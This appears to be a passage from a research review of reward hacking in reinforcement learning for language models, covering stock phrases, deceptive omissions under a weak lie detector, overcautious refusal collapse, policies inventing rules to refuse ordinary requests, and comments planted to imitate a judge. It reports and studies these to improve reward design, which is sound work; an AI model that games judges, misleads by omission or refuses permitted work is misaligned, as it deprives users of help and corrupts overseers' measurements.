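In the reward model's training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The most heavily trained version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. In another example, the chatbot responded to a greeting by saying it was nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

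Among the results with other rewards, this is one of the closest to the suspected effect of a consistency score, because the chatbot got a higher reward by withdrawing from the conversation. The average length of its replies changed by no more than 2%, so checking length would not have revealed the problem. The reward model's predictions were broadly right, since real users did give more hearts. The problem was using hearts to measure how good a conversation was, which makes this a case of an incomplete score. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness.

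Stock openings appeared in another experiment with a trained reward model. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained assistants to answer questions about topics on which they had sensitive information. A lie detector used the model's internal activity to flag suspicious replies. A simulated careful labeller that preferred the truth assessed the flagged replies, and a cheaper one that tended to prefer undetected lies assessed the rest. The reward model learned from their choices.

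The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began nearly every reply with "Unfortunately", usually followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". The Llama models' replies had milder patterns, such as opening with "Certainly" and closing with an offer of more information. GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 1 for templates and strange text, and gave the smallest Qwen model 0.30 and the smallest Llama model 0.25. Larger Llama models scored lower. The ratings compare models of different sizes, so they don't show how much of the templating came from reinforcement learning and how much from the imitation stage before it.

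The Qwen model's opening apology is formulaic but not evasive. In one example, the model then admits that a factory employs children under 14. An apology suits almost any unwelcome disclosure, which may be why the reward model scored it highly.

Evasion appeared in a different model from the same study, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained with a detector that caught about 70% of lies. GPT-4o checked the model's replies using two different prompts. With a simple prompt, it labelled 57.5% of them deceptive, up from 23.5% before training. With a stricter prompt that also counted misleading omissions, it labelled 74.0% deceptive, up from 30.0%. The labels differed on 33 of the trained model's replies, and a human annotator agreed with the stricter prompt's label on 28 of them.

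One of these replies is to a museum curator who asks whether the collection is ready for a gala. The assistant knows that a prized Ming vase is probably a fake, but says that all is going smoothly and talks about a new desk. The rise in deception is unsurprising, because the cheap labeller's preferences rewarded it. But an evaluator who only looked for false statements would have underestimated the rise, because the policy had learned to mislead by leaving things out.

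### Laboratories' rules against boilerplate and self-praise

Models repeated stock phrases in some of AI companies' first experiments with AI judges. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model compares two replies under one of 16 written principles, for example by choosing the less harmful one. A preference model learns from these choices and supplies the reward. After too much training, the policy became harsh with users who made harmful requests, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to them.

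The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and used all 16 when labelling replies. They also made the labels less confident by limiting the judge's preference to between 40% and 60%, because it was nearly always close to 0% or 100% when the judge reasoned before choosing. A preference of 60% corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4, while a preference of 99% corresponds to about 4.6. With the limit, the policy could therefore gain much less reward by taking a favoured style to extremes. The researchers thought these changes made the replies better and more varied, but they based this on reading the replies, not on measurements.

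An earlier Anthropic model had the opposite fault: it answered sensitive questions with canned refusals such as "I can't answer that". *Constitutional AI* suggests that the instructions to human raters were a likely cause. Raters had to choose the more harmless reply, and a refusal is completely harmless. The newer model was almost never evasive. Both models were trained for harmlessness, so the wording of the comparison may have determined whether the model said too little or too much, although other parts of the training also changed.

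Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, wrote rules against some of these habits into its scoring. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) explains that the model compared pairs of its own replies using several rubrics for qualities such as clarity and relevance. According to DigitalOcean, a cloud computing company, the rubrics also banned replies that began with praise or justified themselves.

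*OPD Before RL* (2026) shows why the second ban is useful. During training on rubric scores, a policy increasingly claimed that its replies met the criteria, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user wanted. The judge could give such replies high scores, and it often gave full marks to every reply in a group. To measure the effect, the researchers searched for phrases that claimed success and had a model regrade the replies containing them, with instructions not to reward the claims alone.

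A persona judge could likewise score lines too highly because they open with "As a nurse from Leeds". Under a ban like Moonshot's, Ruth would get no credit for that opening, so her score would depend on the rest of the line.

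## Rewards that penalise factual or safety errors

A policy that answers factual questions can avoid errors by leaving out whatever might be wrong, much as Ruth can avoid contradictions. Researchers have measured this more thoroughly for facts than for personas, partly because factual scoring usually starts by counting claims.

### Scoring the share of correct claims

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write long factual answers. To score an answer, a larger Llama model first extracts the checkable claims. Software then searches Google for evidence on each claim, and the larger model decides whether the evidence supports it. This procedure, VeriScore, originally took about two minutes per answer. The researchers ran its steps in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds and made it usable during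 training.

If an answer contains $T$ claims and the evidence supports $F$ of them, the factual part of the reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1}$$

An answer with nine correct claims out of nine scores 9/10, or 0.90. An answer with 45 correct claims out of 50 scores 45/51, or 0.88. The shorter answer scores higher, although the longer one contains five times as many correct claims.

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also means that an answer with no claims scores 0 and one with a single correct claim scores only 0.5. A consistency judge would give both full marks.

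The formula also shows when another claim is worth making. A claim that is correct with probability $q$ raises the expected score only if

$$q > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

After nine correct claims out of nine, a tenth must be more than 90% likely to be correct to raise the expected score. A policy that can tell its firm knowledge from its guesses should therefore stop when its firm knowledge runs out. A policy that can't tell them apart has no reason to stop, because its expected score, $qT/(T+1)$, keeps rising with the number of claims $T$, where $q$ is the chance that each claim is correct. Under a consistency score, by contrast, a policy that can't predict the verdicts has a reason to be vague, because one flagged claim fails a whole line of dialogue, while one false claim lowers a factual answer's score only slightly.

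### Whether answers lose detail

Chen and colleagues report that a reward for factuality alone led the model to write much shorter and less detailed answers, but their published comparison doesn't show this. With the precision reward alone, correct claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 30.0, while unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.1. The total number of claims fell by about 12%, entirely because there were fewer unsupported ones. The shortening they describe may have occurred in earlier experiments with a different setup.

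Two other steps in the same study give the worry some support. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers generated ten answers to each question and trained the model to imitate the most precise one. Correct claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer, although this stage also taught the model to reason before answering, which may have contributed. They also trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, using only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. The more accurate answer tended to be shorter, so the model would otherwise have learned to be brief.

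Work at the Chinese company Baidu shows a clearer loss of detail. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a reward model that rates the truth of each claim from 0 to 1. Their truthfulness reward is the average rating, so an answer with one perfectly rated claim earns as much as an answer with fifty. They combined it with a checklist of about 11 verified facts per question, drawn from the untrained model's own answers. *Checklist recall* is the share of these facts that an answer states correctly. *Checklist precision* compares only correct statements with contradictions, ignoring missing facts.

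They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with different mixtures of the three rewards. The first two columns of results come from LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, where recall is the number of correct facts divided by 32 and capped at 1. The last two give the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's on two other benchmarks:

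| Reward | Precision | Recall | Preferred on LongFact | Preferred on Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.435 | 0.661 | – | – |
| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8% | 15.3% |
| Truthfulness and checklist precision | 0.679 | 0.434 | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| Truthfulness, checklist precision and recall | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| Checklist precision and recall | 0.424 | 0.678 | 95.0% | 81.5% |

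The truthfulness reward made the answers far more accurate but far less complete. Adding checklist precision helped only a little, because it doesn't penalise omitted facts. Adding recall restored the lost detail while keeping some of the gain in accuracy. All the trained versions also had a small reward for general quality, which wasn't enough to prevent the loss of detail.

On LongFact and Factory, however, recall barely changed under the truthfulness reward (0.614 to 0.633 and 0.239 to 0.243, respectively), and GPT-4.1 still preferred the untrained model. GPT-4.1 was told to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, so it may have credited the untrained model for detailed but false claims.

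### One score, two directions

The same scoring rule can lead one model to make fewer claims and another to make more. In *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 30 times and grouped sentences with similar meanings. A sentence earned +1 if its group had at least two members and −1 otherwise. They then trained the model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one. This score measures agreement between alternative answers rather than with a persona, but in both cases the reward depends on whether the model can make claims that will pass the check.

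On a test of biographies, Phi-3 (4 billion parameters) fell from 88 claims per answer to 67, while Llama 3 (8 billion) rose from 61 to 68. Phi-3 had a higher ratio of one-off claims to repeated ones, so its longer answers received more penalties. Phi-3's preferred answers were about 6% shorter than its rejected ones, while Llama 3's were about 5% longer.

The claims that Phi-3 stopped making after training were mostly wrong. Multiplying claims by precision gives roughly 37 correct claims per answer before training and 35 after it. Under a stricter rule that required three matching sentences instead of two, the model made only 49 claims, of which about 25 were correct. Precision also fell slightly, from 51.8% to 50.4%, so the stricter rule removed correct claims without making the rest more reliable. When the researchers removed the penalty for one-off sentences, the model made almost 100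 claims with a precision of 46.9%.

Training for brevity alone barely improved precision. A version trained to prefer the shortest answer made 11 claims with a precision of 42.8%, compared with 41.7% for the untrained model.

### Correct facts about something else

A policy can also keep its score high by changing the subject. In an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, someone asked the model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The researchers also imagine a more extreme case, in which a model recites the same accurate Wikipedia article whatever the question.

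To counter both short and irrelevant answers, they tested a reward with three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, W$$

The second term rewards detail. The judge is the untrained model, which writes its own answer and then compares it with the trained model's. $W$ is 1 if the judge prefers the trained model's answer, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers tested each version on six sets of factual questions. A different judge, GPT-4o, compared the answers with the untrained model's, and the last column gives the share that it preferred:

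| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Correct claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
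| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail improved both factual measures but made the answers worse. The version with the best factual scores had the lowest win rate. The detail term counts any correct fact, whatever its subject, and general statements are easier to get right than specific ones about an obscure lawyer. The policy could therefore raise both its precision and its number of correct claims by adding general statements.

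The relevance comparison works against this because a page about immigration law should lose to an answer about Leon Wildes. Its effect depends on how it is weighted against detail. When the relevance and detail weights are both 0.1, a policy can make up for a lost comparison with about 2.7 times as many correct facts, since $0.1 \times \ln 2.7$ is about 0.1. With a detail weight of 0.01, it would need about 22,000 times as many. This fits the last two rows, where the win rate falls below 50% only with the larger detail weight.

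Chen and colleagues chose the version with precision and relevance as their main model. The reward and the test both compare answers with the untrained model's, so a higher win rate is partly expected, but the result carried over from a weak judge to a much stronger one. The study includes no human ratings.

Even the main model's answers contain some padding. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model invents a long list of details, including that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine worked there as a psychiatrist. The trained model omits such details and gives the hospital's address, but it also writes that Bellevue has adapted to the needs of the city and to advances in medical science. VeriScore is based on checkable claims, so sentences like this probably don't lower the score.

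### Training that ends in refusal

Some factual rewards explicitly allow the model to evade a question. A common version gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that maximised its expected reward would answer whenever it was more than 50% likely to be right. In practice, training can produce a model that says "I don't know" far more often than that.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, compared several rewards on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. These are their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

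| Training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Fixed +1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

The fixed reward cut errors sharply, but the model gave far fewer right answers than it could have learned to give. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse, refusing 83.0% of the questions and answering only 11.9% correctly, compared with 37.0% when training rewarded only right answers.

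Gao and colleagues trace the problem to groups of replies that contain only errors and refusals, which are common early in training. If six of the policy's eight replies to a hard question are wrong and two are refusals, GRPO gives each refusal an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, these advantages would be the same if a refusal earned only 0.05 more than an error. This may help explain why, in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a refusal reward of 0.05 led search agents trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of the time.

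KARL scores a refusal −1, the same as an error, if at least one reply in the group is right, and +1 if none is. Training begins with a stage that, for many questions, rewards only right answers. The aim is to establish which questions the policy can answer before it learns to refuse.

A KL penalty may not prevent the collapse. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, describe the decision to answer as a gate that opens with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is a learned number and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. If $m$ is the expected reward for answering, $v_0$ the gate's starting value and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, training pushes $v$ in proportion to

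$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[m - \beta(v - v_0)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma'(v)$ approaches zero as refusals approach 100%. It multiplies both the reward and the pull back towards the starting model, so both shrink together. The penalty for refusing every question is also small. For a model that initially answered 88% of questions, the KL divergence of the decision to answer or refuse is only about 2.1, which reduces the reward by 0.02 at $\beta = 0.01$.

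Che and colleagues prove that the collapse occurs if answering everything would lose reward on average and the questions share a limited set of gate parameters. Refusals learned on hard questions then spread to easy ones. The proof doesn't cover ordinary language models, which use the same parameters for deciding whether to answer and for writing the answer. But in a live test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model eventually started answering again in a single run.

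They propose having the model answer every question and state its confidence, and filtering out low-confidence answers only after deployment. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for refusing can also work, reducing wrong answers without severe losses in performance, particularly in larger models.

### Short, safe replies under a safety reward

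Safety training creates a similar incentive, as the canned refusals of Anthropic's early model showed. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists overcautious replies among the common forms of reward hacking with trained reward models.

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward designed to prevent short, empty replies. The model has to resist users who work towards a harmful request over several turns, while still helping everyone else. It decides whether to answer normally, answer with caution or decline. A separate judge then rates the reply for compliance, substance and harm, and the reward depends on which of the three actions was correct.

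When the model should answer normally, a refusal or a clearly harmful reply scores −1. A harmless reply scores up to 1 if it has substance, meaning it contains relevant information, and 0 if it contains only disclaimers and filler. If someone asked where Ruth grew up, a reply saying only that she had a happy childhood would presumably score 0.

The reward for a good reply also depends on length:

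$$\ell = 0.7 + 0.3\,\min\!\left(\frac{\text{length of the reply}}{\text{length of the reference answer}},\ 1\right)$$

A good reply half as long as the reference therefore keeps 85% of its reward, and length beyond the reference adds no reward.

Miah and colleagues explain that without this factor the policy collapses into terse replies with little content, because a full answer risks a bad harm rating, while a short, non-committal one avoids the risk and still gets partial credit. The same mechanism is suspected in consistency training. They offer this explanation as a reason for their design and give no measurements of the collapse alongside it. They also refer to a non-negative reward for refusals, but the published formulas give −1 for refusing when the model should answer, so the explanation may describe an earlier version.

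The protection is weaker for requests that call for caution. There the judge's substance rating doesn't count, and any harmless, on-topic reply scores $\ell$. A very short reply gets about 0.7 and a full-length one gets 1, but a full-length reply that the judge rates borderline gets −0.5. The very short reply therefore has the higher expected reward if a full-length one has more than a 20% chance of being rated borderline. A full-length reply made of safe generalities would do even better, with a reward of 1.

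### Applying the results to personas

The link between relevance and evasion applies most directly to consistency rewards. Like the detail term, the early persona rewards for entailment gave credit for correct facts unrelated to the question. To discourage such replies, a judge needs the question as input. Comparing each reply with a reference reply could also help if the reference is good. If the reference comes from a starting model that already answers with pleasantries, a slightly better pleasantry could still earn a high reward.

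Checklist recall is harder to transfer to dialogue. A persona can serve as the checklist, but a person who recited all of it in every reply would sound absurd. Measuring recall over a whole conversation would make more sense, counting only the facts that the partner's questions call for.

Invented details also need different treatment. VeriScore can look up a claim about a hospital, but it has no record to check for the name of Ruth's first patient. If a judge treated every unsupported detail as an error, the policy would learn to stick to its persona description. A believable character needs some invented details, as long as later lines don't contradict them.

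The incentive to say less is probably weaker in most persona dialogue than in factual answers. In the factual study, VeriScore found no support for nearly half of the untrained Llama model's claims, whereas the judge in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment flagged between 18% and 38% of the untrained model's lines, depending on the role. But omitting a claim can do more harm in dialogue, where a line may contain only one or two, than in a factual answer with 40 claims, which can lose several without much harm.

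Refusal also means something different here, because "I don't know" is the right answer when a model lacks a fact, but Ruth knows where she grew up. A version of KARL's rule would suit her case. Vague replies would get no reward if any reply in the group names Leeds and passes the consistency check, but they would get some reward if every specific reply fails. Developers would need an exception for characters like Henry, who has a reason to dodge the question.

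## What makes a judge exploitable and what reduces it

A consistency reward with extra terms for relevance or length still depends on a judge, and a policy can learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. Researchers have studied this mostly in mathematics, medicine and science, where they can compare the judge's score with a better measure of quality. None of the experiments in this section used a consistency score as the reward, so any conclusions about personas are inferences.

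### Accurate and inaccurate judges

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish judge errors from gaps in a checklist, and they also tested how much the judge's accuracy matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B. They compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of three frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. GPT-4o mini agreed with the majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

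Most of the weaker judge's errors favoured the policy. In science, it gave credit that the majority refused in 19.8% of its verdicts, and did the reverse in 4.4%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They calculated the share that all three reference judges rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
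| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o mini, about two-thirds of newly awarded points were undeserved. This share rose in the same way for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The researchers sorted 53,447 undeserved points by cause. In 36% of cases the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35% the judge credited something that the answer implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a statement on the right topic that didn't make the required claim. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many errors.

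The checklist still had gaps. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the reference judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

### Planting a known bias

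In ordinary training nobody can observe the true quality of a reply, so the bias term in Wang and colleagues' equation remains hidden. They made it visible by adding a bias of their own:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

$J_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary judge's score, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the reply and 0 otherwise. The size of the bonus, $\alpha$, was 0.5 in the main experiments. Both judges were 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, learned either to follow instructions or to answer health questions.

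Each run rewarded one feature: particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. Wang and colleagues dated its start to the step when the biased score had diverged from the clean one and the feature had become common in high-scoring replies.

| Planted bias | Task | Odds ratio before hacking | Onset (training step) |
|---|---|---|---|
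| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Layout | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio, calculated over the first 60 steps, divides the odds that a successful reply had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. Within each task, a higher ratio went with an earlier onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature tends to accompany good answers, ordinary training on the task makes it more common before the policy has learned anything about the bonus.

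Six runs are too few to establish a general law, but the pattern is discouraging for consistency training. If success means passing the consistency check, vague replies are associated with success from the start. In the running example, vague replies never fail the check, so their odds ratio for passing would be infinite.

Once a policy has found a feature, how fast the feature spreads seems to depend on how easily the policy can produce it. When asked directly for each feature, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the layout in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. The layout also spread most slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring replies, whatever the size of the bonus. Any dialogue model can easily produce vague replies, so difficulty would hardly slow their spread.

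Rewarding self-praise could do large damage. On a health benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the clean score, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent to detect when hacking begins, using only the prompts, checklists, replies and visible scores. It compares early replies with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and narrows down when the change began. Across the six onsets, its best version was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs. A monitor for vague dialogue would also need to compare replies over time, because a single bland line looks harmless.

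### Judge quality or the gap between judge and policy

A developer might expect a judge to resist hacking as long as it is much more capable than the policy. If this capability gap determines how quickly the policy learns to hack the judge, a judge that works for a small policy may fail with a larger one. Developers can test a judge once and reuse it if its own quality matters more than the gap.

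Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested these accounts on school mathematics. The policies were Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had 0.6 to 8 billion. The judges saw no reference answers, and training used no KL penalty. Records of the judge's verdicts on new problems exist for 11 of the 12 policy-judge pairings, and in all 11 the judge accepted more answers as training went on. But average accuracy on those problems did not rise by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 pairings. In the worst case, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

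The accepted answers included fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one example, every step is right except the final sum, where the policy adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31.

Wang measured how deeply each policy fooled its judge by how far the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers moved from its starting value towards 100%. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). For the smaller policy, the depth was 98% with a Qwen judge of 1.5 billion parameters, 82% with one of 3 billion and 37% with one of 7 billion. Size was a poor guide across model families, since Llama and OLMo judges about as large as the largest Qwen judge reached 67% and 85%.

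The evidence on how quickly a policy learns to fool its judge is weaker. The capability gap was larger between the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and its 3-billion judge than between the 1.5-billion policy and its 7-billion judge. If a larger gap slowed the policy down, the smaller policy should have taken at least as long to fool its judge, but it got halfway after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger one. A second comparison chosen in advance had a result in the same direction. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of judge quality from that of the gap statistically, and only one of them had a judge smaller than the policy.

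### Predicting the first exploit

A judge's weakness can affect training only if the policy sometimes produces the kind of reply that exploits it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in one number:

$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat p\,\text{FPR}$$

A pattern's exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards per training step for replies that follow it, $N \hat p \, \mathrm{FPR}$. Here $N$ is the number of replies per step, $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's replies that follow the pattern, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of those replies that the judge wrongly accepts.

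Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on mathematics problems, using seven judges. They studied 14 reply patterns that contain no mathematics but that some judges mark as correct. Only 19 of 174,760 replies from the original model fit these patterns, so the researchers added examples to the fine-tuning data. Each pattern made up between 0.3% and 4% of that data, depending on the run.

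The policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in six and the highest starting frequency in two. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure was lower on one of exposure's two factors, false-positive rate or starting frequency. The policy exploited the higher-exposure pattern first in all six.

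Blocking known exploits one at a time seems to be a weak defence. When the researchers blocked the winning pattern in two of the runs, another replaced it, and the first exploit appeared only 10 to 20 steps later than before.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Under GRPO, an accepted reply earns more when most of the others in its group fail. Lyu and colleagues capture this with a second score:

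$$\hat p\;\frac{\text{FPR} - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

Here $q_0$ is the judge's average acceptance rate for the starting policy. A pattern becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the average reply.

Applying this score to vague dialogue is an inference that nobody has tested. A consistency judge is usually right to find no contradiction in a vague reply, so the false-positive rate here has to mean the share of vague replies that pass, whether or not they deserve to. In the running example, 20% of replies are vague, all of them pass, and the average pass rate is 82%, which gives a score of about 0.09. A mathematical pattern that makes up 4% of replies and passes 63% of the time, against an average of 21%, scores about 0.04. Vague replies score higher because they are five times as common, even though each one earns less than a reply that uses the mathematical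 pattern.

The consistency scores also suggest that the patient was the role most at risk in Abdulhai and colleagues' study. After SFT, 98% of the chat partner's lines passed, so a line that always passed had almost no advantage over the rest. Only 56% of the patient's lines passed. If safe lines were equally common in both roles and always passed, training would favour them about six times as strongly for patients. Small talk might not be safe for a patient with depression, but deflection often would be. This estimate assumes GRPO, whereas the patients were trained with PPO, so only its direction is informative. That direction is consistent with the trained patients' low ratings for informativeness.

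Developers could make this check before training with relatively few replies. Lyu and colleagues measured how often each pattern appeared in 4,000 sampled replies, about 5% of the number in one training run. For a persona model, an evaluator would label each reply in a similar sample as vague or specific and compare how often the judge passes each kind.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Judges are usually more accurate when they write out their reasoning before giving a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also makes them harder to exploit. The researchers treated GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9 on a broad mix of user requests. They then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with each judge and had the gold-standard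 judge score the policies' responses.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Policy's gold-standard score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with checklists | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 89.3 | kept rising |

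The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, multiplied by 100. They don't predict the outcome of training. The judge with the highest agreement was exploited, while the one with the lowest produced policies that kept improving on the gold-standard score. A human validation study like the one for the persona judge is therefore weak evidence that the judge will resist exploitation in training.

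Liu and colleagues then read 100 replies from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In all of them, the policy refused an ordinary request, invented a rule that forbade it, and added an assessment that praised the refusal. For example, when a user asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, the policy answered that it wasn't allowed to write essays.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the popular benchmark Arena-Hard. On creative writing, the policy won 89.6% of comparisons with a baseline model, a higher win rate than Google's Gemini 2.5. The researchers rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions to describe the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, which may help explain why they shared the weakness.

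This needless refusal is the most extreme evasion in any of these experiments. The judge's instructions called for helpful answers that follow the request, so giving the refusal a high score was a judge error. In consistency training, the suspected cause of evasion is instead the score's built-in advantage for vague replies. Adding helpfulness to the score would remove that advantage, but a policy might still learn to write vague replies that the judge mistakes for helpful ones.

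Reasoning judges also require a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used 64 GPUs for about five days to train a policy for 1,200 steps, and half of those GPUs ran only the judge. Judges that reasoned more briefly needed less compute but led to worse policies.

### Adding a critic

If a judge overlooks mistakes, a second model can point them out. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that favoured the solver.

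Averaging eight verdicts did not stop the policy from exploiting the judge. Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's own, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's scores rose while the policy's accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same policy also plays a critic that sees the solution and argues against it. If the solver's reward is $r$, the critic's is $1-r$. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the critic is used only in training. Users would see only the solver's first answer.

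Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak through many further training steps, which is more useful because a developer who can't measure accuracy, as in most dialogue, has no reliable way to stop at the peak.

Debate training took longer to reach its peak because it used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted about half of each batch to the critic. The critic also learned to exploit the judge. It used emphatic formatting and quibbled over the wording of problems, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also shortened its explanations of real mistakes.

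Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations and errors. Letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the judge's weakness. Several alternatives that use less compute did no better than training without a critic. These included critics that didn't learn alongside the solver and judges that compared pairs of solutions.

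In persona training, a critic might have caught the student who discussed Napoleon when he should have proposed case studies. But a critic rewarded for winning would probably attack every invented detail, such as the name of Ruth's first patient, and this could encourage vague replies, which give it little to attack. To avoid this, the judge would have to decide both whether the reply was consistent and whether it answered the question.

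### Dropping criteria at random

A checklist that stays the same throughout training gives the policy a fixed target. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random part of each checklist from the reward at every step. They scored all replies to the same prompt against the same reduced checklist, so GRPO could still compare them fairly.

The method should weaken shortcuts that depend on a single criterion. Let $\delta_k$ be a reply's lead over its group on criterion $k$, $w_k$ the weight of that criterion and $f$ the share of criteria removed. If each criterion drops out independently, the reply's total lead has the following mean and variance:

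$$(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

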